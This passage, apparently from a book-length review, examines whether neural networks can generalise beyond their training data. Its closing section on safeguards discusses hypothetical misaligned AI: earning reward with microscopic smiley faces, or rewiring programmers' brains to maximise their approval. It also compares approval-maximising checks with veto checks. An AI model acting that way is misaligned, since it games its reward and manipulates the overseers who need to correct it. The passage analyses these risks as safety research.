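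The strongest evidence implicates the training objective, but it comes only from small, simplified tasks. Finding a parent that two children share resembles finding a generic space. But the parent already exists and the connections are exact, whereas blending photosynthesis and bread requires inventing the shared description and judging whether it fits. The leading chatbots are also trained further after next-token prediction, and many reason before they answer, which Nagarajan and colleagues did not study. They doubt that written reasoning alone would produce enough variety, because a model might have to list a huge number of candidates.

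The required answer format in Schapiro and colleagues' test may have introduced the same planning problem. It puts the name of the blend before its generic space, so a model that answers immediately has to choose a blend before it has written down what the two inputs have in common, much as the network has to write the children before the parent. Reversing the order would be an easy way to test whether this matters.

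The sampling method explains a lack of variety better than a lack of validity. More randomness might have made the testimony opera and the docu-opera less alike, but it would not itself correct a poorly fitting generic space. It could help indirectly by giving a model more attempts to choose from. However, the model or someone else would have to recognise the good ones, and the three judges in this experiment agreed with a human rater only two-thirds of the time.

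## Whether networks can go beyond recombining their training data

Even a perfect blend combines two concepts that already exist. Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, argues that people occasionally add an idea that can't be made by combining earlier ones. He claims that neural networks can't do this, however good they become at combining.

### The span of a set of ideas

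In linear algebra, the span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by scaling them and adding them together. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane. Any mixture of the two has 0 as its third number, so it stays in that plane. By analogy, Heninger defines the span of a set of ideas as all possible recombinations of those ideas and their parts.

His case against networks starts from their design. Each layer combines the outputs of the layer before it and passes the result through a simple function. A network has only its architecture, its training data, the current input and sometimes some random numbers to work with, and Heninger claims that its output is always a recombination of these. He turns this into a list of things that he would be surprised to see by 2050:

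- A language model that has seen only one language makes up a new one.
- An image classifier that has learned to match words with pictures comes up with grammar.
- An image model that has never seen any text comes up with writing.
- An image model that knows only photographs and realistic paintings arrives at cubism.
- A system that has learned to fit classical physics to measurements arrives at quantum mechanics.
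- A theorem prover that knows only Euclid's geometry arrives at hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has more than one parallel through a given point.

Chess programs advanced the pawn at the edge of the board in the middlegame more often than grandmasters did, and the grandmasters later learned the strategy from them. Heninger replies to this apparent counterexample that the programs found the strategy by searching through sequences of moves. It was new compared with known strategies, but it still belonged to the much larger set of combinations of legal moves.

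This reply could undermine his argument, because every invention may be a search through some larger set. Heninger answers that the right set may be very hard to identify, may not exist, or may be too big to search. His example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In 1977 a school for deaf children opened in Nicaragua with 40 pupils. Deaf people there typically had a few hundred gestures to communicate with their families, but no language. The school had 400 pupils by 1983, and a few years later a visiting linguist found that they had invented a language with its own grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in under ten years by trying out gestures.

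The example does show that the children did not search blindly, but it leaves open what they did instead. Their brains, shaped by millions of years of evolution, may have narrowed the search, much as architecture and training do for a network. Heninger's other argument about people has a similar weakness. He points out that there were once no thoughts in the world, so some organism must have had the first one. But evolution produced that organism by varying what existed and keeping what worked, and a computer can do that too.

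Heninger says he expects not to convince most readers and that his argument rests partly on intuition. He also admits that it may be impossible to test whether a chess program found a strategy by searching moves or by thinking about strategy. If every success can count as a search through a larger set, no result could refute the claim. The predictions are easier to test because each one restricts what the network has seen.

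### Generalising into a new dimension

The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar idea independently and gave it a mathematical form. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides generalisation into three kinds, depending on where a new point lies relative to the data. Suppose someone has measured the temperature at two places on a straight road, at kilometre 0 and kilometre 10. Other places can then be written as weighted sums of these two, with weights that add up to 1:

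x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, where α₁ + α₂ = 1

- **Interpolation** covers points in the convex hull of the data, where every weight is between 0 and 1. Kilometre 5 has the weights 0.5 and 0.5.
- **Extrapolation** covers points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, where weights may also be negative or greater than 1. Kilometre 15 has the weights −0.5 and 1.5.
- **Hyperpolation** covers points outside both. A farm 3 kilometres north of the road is an example, because every weighted sum of places on the road is also on the road.

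It may seem impossible to say anything useful about the farm, but Ord shows that data on a line sometimes reveal what lies beside it. Suppose that measurements along a line follow the curve

f(x) = √(x² + 1)

which is a hyperbola. Let this line be the row y = 1 in a plane. The constant 1 might then really be y², which gives

f(x, y) = √(x² + y²)

This is the distance from the point (0, 0). If we plot it as a height, the surface is a cone, and the hyperbola is a vertical slice through it. Other surfaces match the data equally well but make different predictions elsewhere:

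| Surface | Value at x = 3, y = 1 | Value at x = 3, y = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| √(x² + y²), the cone | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| √(x² + y) | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| √(x² + 1), the same curve in every row | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Ord prefers the cone because it is simpler than its slice and has no arbitrary constant. A lamp near a wall often casts a patch of light with a hyperbolic edge, and anyone who sees that edge and pictures the cone of light filling the room has inferred the cone from its slice.

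The data alone don't determine this choice, but Ord points out that interpolation and extrapolation also depend on a preference for simple or smooth functions. In an online discussion of Ord's paper, a reader objected that interpolation works for any set of points, whereas the paper's convincing examples are all slices of something simpler. Ord thinks it's possible that only such cases have a best answer other than repeating the same curve in every row. These cases could still matter a great deal in science, where a good theory is often simpler than the observations it explains.

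Heninger sees a larger gap between hyperpolation and the kind of invention he has in mind. In most of Ord's examples, the solver is given the new dimension and only has to work out how the function behaves along it. Whoever invented writing was not given the new dimension. Ord suggests that someone who saw only the hyperbola, and knew nothing of a larger space, should perhaps still think of the cone, but this applies only when the data contain a strong hint.

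Networks can hyperpolate in some circumstances. Marcus's copying problem required this because the third digit was always 0 in training, and networks with shared weights solved it. Ord gives the example of software that turns a photograph into a short film. Because a photograph shows a single moment, the software has to generalise into the dimension of time to predict the next few seconds. These networks do it well because they trained on many films, each of which shows how a first frame continues. Ord presumes that they learned this mostly by interpolating and extrapolating from those films. So a network can hyperpolate from a single input while mostly interpolating and extrapolating from its training data.

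### What counts as outside the data

If "recombining" means interpolating, networks routinely go beyond it. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies in the convex hull of the training examples.

A simple calculation shows why. Take 99 training examples and one new one, all drawn from the same distribution, and describe each by a list of independent numbers. The new example's first number is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it lies between the smallest and largest training values with 98% probability. For the new example to be in the convex hull of the training examples, every number in its list must lie within the training range. With 200 numbers, the probability is at most 0.98²⁰⁰, which is less than 2%. More training examples raise the probability, but the number needed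 grows exponentially with the length of the list.

Because images have thousands of dimensions, new ones should fall outside the convex hull of the training images, yet networks classify them well. This doesn't refute Heninger, because the span he describes is much larger than a convex hull. A new photograph of a dog is hardly a new idea, even if it lies outside the hull of all earlier photographs.

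The affine hull has the opposite problem, because it can easily include everything. For images of 784 pixels, if 785 photographs do not all lie in one lower-dimensional flat subspace, every possible image of that size is a weighted sum of them, including every cubist one. By Ord's definition, a network that went from these photographs to cubism would only be extrapolating.

Ord acknowledges that his definition would need some adjustment for data that lie on a curved surface, such as the positions of mobile phones on the Earth. Under the unadjusted definition, a point deep underground is an interpolation between phones on opposite sides of the planet, but if we measure along the Earth's surface, reaching that point requires hyperpolation. Whether a network has gone beyond its data therefore depends on how we describe the data.

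The comparison with vectors also fails at another point, because a network does not compute a linear combination of its inputs. Two simple units are enough to compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

A network with nonlinear units can output 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (1, 1). A linear combination w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that gives 1 for the first two inputs must give 2 for the third. The restriction that keeps sums of vectors in their plane therefore doesn't apply to networks. If "recombination" covers everything such a network can compute, it excludes almost nothing, since a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Any limit would have to come from which functions training finds.

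There is also no agreed definition of "span" for ideas. Ord remarks that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes well beyond the Bible's ideas. Whether the explanation counts as recombination therefore depends on whether one compares words or ideas. Evolution similarly rearranges a four-letter genetic code through mutation, and some of the results are organs that no earlier organism had. Language models also write in a code that can express new ideas, so nothing prevents them from producing one. The harder part is recognising which of the many possible texts are worth keeping. The environment tests what evolution produces, but a network needs its own judgment or an outside check.

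### Models that know nothing after a certain year

A more direct test is whether a network can make a discovery it has never read about. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test of whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs. A team of experts would act as research assistants and supply the results of any experiment the system requests, provided it was possible at the time.

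In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) predicts that language models would fail to invent general relativity, because he argues that they have no mechanism for abduction, which is inventing a hypothesis to explain what one sees. He distinguishes abduction from deduction, which derives consequences from a rule, and induction, which derives a rule from many cases. Zahavy concludes that general relativity required abduction because Einstein had too few observations for induction and nobody can deduce a theory's axioms.

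This explains why the step is hard, but it doesn't show that a network can't take it. A learner with scarce data needs good prior assumptions, which a network might acquire. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a model that also learns from images and represents how the physical world behaves. Such a model could also be a neural network, so his argument applies to language models rather than to networks in general.

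Telling a modern chatbot to pretend that it is 1911 would not be a fair test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion weights had to identify which of two rival proposals reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, about chance, with arbitrary labels instead. It still recognised relativity every time from its formula. The names also helped with two episodes that the researchers had made up, so memory of the history can't be the whole explanation. The experiment covered only five episodes and one model, but it shows how much a familiar description can help.

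The most direct attempt so far is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Zhang (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in Nature, describes the results. Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and gave it the elevator thought experiment that later helped Einstein develop general relativity. In one answer, the model wrote that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the thought. Most of its attempts failed, and it usually just imitated the language of old texts.

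Even the good answer may not have been a discovery. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-1900, which appears to be Hla's model, learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models. Those modern models were trained on text that covers light quanta, so the idea could have reached GPT-1900 through their answers.

Luo and colleagues measured such leakage by asking about historical events before and after each model's cut-off. They also gave the models a set of difficult school science questions, mostly with four possible answers:

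| Model | Weights | Cut-off | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 22.9% |

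(An answer counted as recall if it gave correct information about the event, even with the wrong year. For the first three models, the recall figures are for versions trained to follow instructions, and the science scores are for versions without that training.)

The leakage looks small, but a single modern account of relativity could spoil a test of discovery. Leaks can also be hard to detect in a weak model, because it fails to recall most of its training text, including the text that was meant to be there. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM with particular care, yet its output showed knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a periodical that began before 1913 and whose later volumes were labeled with the first volume's date.

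Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) had similar trouble with their model, talkie. They report in *Introducing talkie* that it can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite its cut-off at the end of 1930.

A bigger problem with drawing conclusions from these failures is that GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on school science questions. Its failure to derive relativity is therefore very weak evidence about what networks can do. Historical models are weak partly because old text is scarce and full of scanning errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. They estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model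 would allow a fairer test, though it would still be far less capable than today's leading models.

Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to program, though they have not reported any tests of scientific discovery. The models were given a few examples of Python and 100 attempts at each new problem. They solved only a small share of the problems, all with one-line programs or slight changes to an example. In one case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a modest success, but the model applied the idea of reversing an operation in a language that did not exist when its training text was written.

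Artificial worlds avoid the problem of leaks. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing whether AI systems can find simple theories to describe invented worlds with hidden laws. A related experiment by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, which Zhang describes, used simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The network produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong.

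The data contained the evidence for a single law, so the network did not need to go beyond its data to find it. It failed because it lacked a strong enough preference for one simple rule that fits every case. Ord's inference from the hyperbola to the cone requires the same preference. However, this was only one network, and a different design or training method might produce that preference.

### New theorems as evidence

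Zhang reports that in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2024 Ord had found it suggestive that general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science, but that observation is now out of date.

Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search. He adds that the system also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he doesn't compare the advance to Einstein's leap. The result refutes the claim that networks can only repeat what people already know. It is much weaker evidence against Heninger's view, because he expects networks to be excellent at recombination, and recombining known ideas can settle an open problem.

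More results of this kind would not decide the question. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a set of problems posed by Erdős, and OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. Even if a model solved every problem in the set and every proof in the manuscripts was correct, Heninger's conditions would not be met, because verifying a proof does not show where its ideas came from.

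Heninger's predictions require that certain ideas be absent from a network's training data. Modern mathematical texts describe hyperbolic geometry and many other cases in which mathematicians changed an axiom or extended a concept. If a model trained on these texts changes an axiom in another field, it may be applying a move that appears many times in its training data. Nobody can list every idea in that data, so a sceptic can always suggest that the decisive one was there. The same objection applies to mathematicians, who have also read the literature, so a fair comparison would have to hold both to the same standard. Heninger accepts that some apparent acts of human genius turn out to be recombinations.

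His geometry prediction would be among the easier ones to test properly. Computers can generate Euclidean proofs in any quantity, so the training data need not include human text that might mention later discoveries. Deciding what counts as success would be harder. A program could replace "exactly one parallel" with "more than one" by a trivial change of symbols and start deriving consequences, such as that the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The Italian mathematician Girolamo Saccheri derived many such consequences in 1733, but he was looking for a contradiction and believed that he had vindicated Euclid. Mathematicians usually credit the invention of hyperbolic geometry to people who worked a century later and accepted the consequences as a consistent geometry. A network would also have to accept them as one, and the researchers would need to decide beforehand what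 output would show that it had.

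## Separate components that help networks generalise

The network that produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each simulated planetary system lacked a strong bias toward a single rule that covers every case. Varied training data can sometimes create this bias. A designer can also build it in by dividing the network into modules, since a module that never receives the details of a case can't learn a rule that depends on them.

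### Passing on comparisons only

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of networks that have a relational bottleneck. In these networks, the part that perceives items passes only the relations between them to the part that reasons, which never receives the items themselves.

Suppose a network sees a triangle, a square and another triangle, and has to recognise the pattern ABA. An encoder turns each picture into an embedding, say (1, 0) for a triangle and (0, 1) for a square. The network then compares the pictures by their inner product, which means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. Two triangles give 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and a triangle and a square give 0. The later layers receive only this table:

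| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Now the network sees a star, a moon and another star. Neither shape occurred in training. If the embedding is (0.6, 0.8) for a star and (−0.8, 0.6) for a moon, the dot product of two stars is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the dot product of a star and a moon is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The table is the same as before, so the later layers must give the same answer. A star followed by two moons would produce a different table, because the second and third pictures would match.

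Transformers compute similar tables, which is why they can learn to label strings of unseen symbols. But they also pass on the contents of the tokens, so their later layers might learn that triangles usually come first instead of learning the pattern. The bottleneck prevents this, but it still depends on the encoder. If the moon's embedding were (0.8, 0.6), its inner product with the star would be 0.96, and the table would be almost the same as for three identical pictures.

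A plain inner product is also the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish "next" from "previous", the relations that language models handled so poorly. The Abstractor avoids this problem by making two versions of each embedding and comparing the first version of one object with the second version of the other. For example, if the first version of a number n is (n, 1) and the second is (1, −n), comparing 5 with 3 gives 5 − 3 = 2, and comparing 3 with 5 gives −2. The Abstractor learned to sort objects with considerably less training than a transformer.

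### Four training problems

*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) tested an early network of this kind, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). Its controller, the reasoning part, stores a note in memory next to the embedding of each picture. When a new picture arrives, the memory compares it with the stored ones and gives the controller mainly the note attached to the closest match, never the picture. The controller can therefore learn to use one note as "A" whatever A looks like.

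The researchers used 100 images of characters and tested the networks only on images excluded from training. In the hardest condition, the networks trained on two images for the first task below and five for the others. Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks and 25% on the last two.

| Task | ESBN, fewest images | Transformer, fewest images | Transformer, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two images are the same | 100% | 72.3% | 100% |
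| Find the pair with the same relation as a given pair | 95.0% | 79.8% | 99.98% |
| Complete a set of three | 99.7% | 32.1% | 95.0% |
| Complete an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern | 99.2% | 67.1% | 97.1% |

The hardest condition of the first task provided only four training problems. The ESBN had a large advantage in that condition, but the transformer nearly matched it when trained on 50 images. So the bottleneck mainly reduced the variety of data the network needed. The 2023 review estimates that comparable networks with a memory but no bottleneck need about ten times as much training data to learn relational tasks.

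The ESBN's performance depended on more than the bottleneck. Every network in the table also rescaled the embeddings within each problem relative to one another. Without this step, the ESBN scored about 50% on the first task however many images it had trained on, although Webb and colleagues note that more tuning might have helped.

A more serious criticism is that the ESBN compared whole pictures rather than the objects in them. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, found that it generalised perfectly to new kinds of shape when every shape was in the centre of its picture, but could not learn the task when the shapes appeared in random positions. They then showed the trained networks pairs of identical noise images and inverted pixels in one image of each pair. Inverting a single pixel changed the estimated probability of "same" from almost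 1 to almost 0.

Webb's team had interpreted similar failures as a sign that the ESBN needs another component to separate the objects first. Puebla and Bowers therefore tested a successor with such a component, using 13 sets of shapes that looked unlike the training shapes. The successor answered 73.9% of same-or-different questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary image network. On the harder task of matching relations between pairs, the successor scored 62.5% and the ordinary network 62.6%. The successor tended to focus on the objects, so separating them was not enough to make the relation generalise to the new shapes.

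A bottleneck can thus make a rule general while leaving its concepts too narrow. It may also discard information that a vague concept needs. Whether a container counts as a cup depends partly on its contents, which comparing its shape with that of other containers won't reveal. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasoning mixes relations with concrete content, and suggest a graded bottleneck that lets some of the content through. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a relational bottleneck can lead a network to separate the feature dimensions its task requires. In the example of cups and bowls, a person had to choose those dimensions.

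### Same modules, different connections

Designers also have to decide how to connect the modules. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) showed that this choice strongly affects generalisation. The networks answered questions of the form "Is there an A left of a B?" about pictures containing five letters or digits. With 36 characters and four spatial relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character. The networks learned from 144 questions, spread over a million pictures, and had to answer the other 4,896.

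The best design was nearly perfect and used three modules in a tree. One handled the first character, another the second, and the third combined their results to judge the relation. A network with the same modules in a chain, each passing its result to the next, did barely better than guessing on new questions. Two general-purpose networks fell in between, with error rates of 14% and 35%.

The researchers had chosen the successful layout themselves. They then let the network learn whether to use the tree or the chain. With one type of module, networks that began with a 10% probability of using the tree kept favouring the chain and got 32% of the new questions wrong, compared with 0.2% for networks that began at 90%. A realistic task would have far more than two possible layouts, so even 10% is a high starting probability for the successful one.

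In another experiment, the team kept the tree fixed but let each module learn which words in the question to attend to. The average error rate was 27% when each character had one partner in training, 3% with two partners and 0.2% with 18. More varied training data could therefore reduce how much a designer has to specify by hand.

One of the general-purpose networks found a suitable division by itself, but not reliably. In 3 of its 15 runs on the hardest version, one unit concentrated on the first character and another on the second, and the error rate was only about 0.5%. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) describes how modules commonly become coupled during training and fail to develop separate functions.

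These were small networks, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more favourable to learned specialisation. Llama's attention heads learned to divide the work on ABA puzzles, and Li and Webb's small networks learned to represent roles from varied data alone. Attention heads are not modules in the strict sense, since they all read from and write to the same embeddings, but a useful division of labour can still arise without being designed.

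### A new language in every lesson

If variety matters this much, training might replace the modules. Lake and Baroni (2023) tested this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, using tiny invented languages in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles.

In one invented language, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it. "Dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green, because "kiki" puts the blue of "lug" before the green, red, green of "wif blicket dax".

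Lake and Baroni asked people to study 14 examples and then interpret ten new instructions. The 25 participants included in the analysis gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The researchers also trained a standard transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A word could stand for a colour in one task and an operation in the next, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from each task's examples instead of memorising them. This approach is called meta-learning because the network learns how to learn a new task.

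The transformer was right 82.4% of the time on the language that people had learned, which was not among the training tasks. The close match with people is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately added human-like mistakes to the training answers, at about the rate people made them. The network's most probable answers are a better measure of its ability, and in the best of ten training runs they were all correct.

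A second experiment had no correct answers. People guessed what seven instructions meant without seeing any examples, and 17 of 29 chose the same kind of pattern, with one circle for each word, in the same order as the words. After training on people's guesses, the transformer produced this pattern in 65% of its attempts. So a network can learn which of several defensible answers people prefer, though this one learned it directly from people's responses. Scoring letter-string answers as right or wrong can't measure such preferences.

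The method also helped on SCAN, a test of turning commands into actions. One part of SCAN gives a single example of "jump" and then asks for combinations such as "jump around right twice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of these wrong, and the new training reduced the error rate to 0.22%. For these longer problems, Lake and Baroni made the network's processing of its examples somewhat modular, so only the tests with invented languages support the claim that no special modules are necessary.

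The network still got every answer wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than it had practised, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test. Lake and Baroni concede that it doesn't automatically handle forms of generalisation it hasn't practised. A critic can therefore say that it learned a family of tasks rather than a general ability to combine concepts. Its designers still had to supply knowledge, now through the training data rather than the architecture, by deciding what kinds of grammar it would practise.

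### Six roles for one language model

Modules can also surround an already trained language model. Language models sometimes propose a path between two unconnected rooms, even though they can identify the same path as invalid when prompted about it separately. They don't use this ability when proposing the path, much as some models failed to apply a relation they had found.

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, addressed this with the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). It divides planning into functions that neuroscience and earlier planning research had identified, and gives each one to a separately prompted copy of GPT-4:

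1. The TaskDecomposer sets an intermediate goal.
2. The Actor proposes moves.
3. The Monitor checks the moves against the rules and sends invalid ones back with an explanation.
4. The Predictor works out what situation each remaining move would lead to.
5. The Evaluator estimates how many steps would then be left.
6. The Orchestrator decides whether the system has reached the goal.

One test was a disguised text version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, MAP made no invalid moves and solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 asked only for a step-by-step solution. MAP also solved some four-disk problems, although its examples had at most three disks. The other methods solved almost none of these. MAP solved every problem on another task, which required finding the shortest path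 to the larger of two rewards. But when the rewards changed after the first description, it did no better than GPT-4 given a few solved examples.

MAP calls the model many more times than a single answer requires, so some of its advantage could come from extra computation. But it also beat a method in which several copies of GPT-4 with the same role debated the answer, and another that searched through possible steps, which suggests that the different roles helped. Because every module was GPT-4, the modules coordinated abilities it already had and can't have supplied a basic one it lacked. GPT-4 could also make mistakes when acting as the Monitor.

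Kambhampati and colleagues prefer a checker that isn't a language model. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the model only generates candidate plans, and external critics test them. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) explains that each critic specialises in a different aspect of the plan. If a plan fails, the system prompts the model again. A plan that passes a sound verifier is correct to the extent that the verifier's description of the problem is correct.

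Suppose a model produces a correct plan 20% of the time and its attempts are independent. With a perfect verifier and ten attempts, the system succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even though the network itself hasn't improved. The verifier can't help if the network never produces a correct plan, and it helps much less if the attempts repeat the same mistake. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that further training on planning problems only turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory, so the plans would still need checking.

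GPT-4's scores are weak evidence about current models. Reasoning models can do some of what MAP's modules do by proposing a step, checking it and trying another within one long answer. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) nevertheless calls today's leading language models "planning-fragile" and compares them to patients with damage to the front of the brain, who speak fluently but can't carry out plans. That comparison is an analogy rather than a measurement, and GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against it.

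The gap has therefore probably narrowed a great deal, but ARC-AGI-3 differs from MAP's tasks. A fair comparison would test a current model on those tasks with and without the modules. Surrounding software still matters, since Astra did much better with OpenAI's memory features, as GPT-4 had with a code interpreter.

### Knowing what to compare

These components help most when someone can specify in advance what each must do. Bahdanau's team knew that each question had two objects and one relation, and a Monitor can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi against the rules. With enough varied data, a single network may learn a suitable way to divide the task, so the success of modules doesn't show that they were necessary. Often they reduce the data needed or coordinate existing abilities. The ESBN and the module networks were also neural networks, so their successes are evidence against a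 general barrier for neural networks.

An analogy between vague concepts is a harder case because the right comparison may become clear only while solving it, so a designer who chooses the comparison beforehand can settle much of the puzzle for the network. In Copycat, for example, one problem is to change mrrjjj in the way that abc changed to abd. A bottleneck that tests letters only for sameness would preserve the groups of one, two and three equal letters, which a solver needs for the subtler answer, mrrjjjj. But it would hide the alphabetical order of abc and the fact that k follows j, which the obvious answer, mrrkkk, requires.

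## Separate components as safeguards

Designers also use modules to stop the rest of a system from doing harm. Such harm often begins with a vague concept that the system learned from clear cases. The system extends the concept in an unintended way to a case unlike any of those, then acts on the result.

The best-known example comes from a dispute between the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In 2001 Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then wiring this ability into more complex machines so that human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that led to it. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling and frowning faces might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a powerful enough AI could earn its reward by filling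 the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that even simple networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face. He also argued that the story contradicts itself, because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to see this difference. In a June 2006 email, Hibbard added that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks.

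Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) replies that telling two things apart is different from deciding which category they belong to. A program can tell any two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but whether a new photograph counts as a smile depends on the concept. Suppose a system is trained on three smiles, marked as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked as negative. It is then given a fourth human smile and two molecular smiley faces. One concept includes only the human smile and another includes all three, but both fit every training example.

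A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts of a smile, each dividing the images into smiles and everything else. Each labelled image halves the number of concepts that fit the labels, so a million labelled images still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). Which of these concepts the system learns depends on its inductive bias.

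On its own, this count doesn't establish a hard limit, because it applies equally to dogs, which networks recognise very well. Hibbard was right that a network can learn to reject smiley faces. But *Magical Categories* also argues, more convincingly, that some new cases raise questions nobody had to consider when labelling the old ones. For example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a system whether switching off the life support of someone with severe brain damage is murder.

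Hibbard's contradiction also disappears under his own design, because the module that recognises happiness is fixed early while the rest of the system keeps learning. The rest may well learn to tell a smiley face from a human face, and also learn that both produce the reward. Even a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough, since the machine could earn its reward by forcing people's faces into permanent smiles.

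Language models have changed this debate. The October 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now expect less difficulty, given that GPT-4 seems to follow directions and stay within moral constraints fairly well. The essay avoids claiming that they thought AI wouldn't understand human values. GPT-4's behaviour suggests that a network can learn a usable concept of what people want from ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, or about whether a system will act on that concept.

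### Asking the programmers first

An obvious safeguard is code that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers intended. Yudkowsky's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) warns against imagining this as a conscience that restrains the AI's natural impulses. An AI has no impulses apart from its program, and it will not reconsider a bad instruction unless someone has built a part that does so.

Checking code would be one such component. Yudkowsky called it "an extremely good idea" in 2011, but he warned that if the code has the AI maximise the programmers' satisfaction, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any improvement to the program.

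In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) found it odd that an AI that has to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before asking them. A longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction. A designer could give efficiency a lower priority.

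The two men were describing different designs. In Yudkowsky's version, approval is a quantity to maximise, so tampering with the people who give it is one way to get a high score. In Loosemore's, the check is a veto, and a plan to rewire someone's brain also needs approval. A veto is clearly the better design, but it has to apply to the right plans. A system that asked about every small action would be useless, but one that asked only about plans to manipulate the programmers would have to recognise manipulation, which is another vague concept. Rewiring their brains is clearly manipulation, but describing a plan in its most flattering light is a borderline case.

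### Many weak constraints

Loosemore's larger argument is about how an AI stores its goals. He contrasts two kinds of design. A "Canonical Logical AI" reasons with explicit statements, has explicit goals, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. In a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", many simple elements keep adjusting until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Copycat arrived at its answers in a somewhat similar way.

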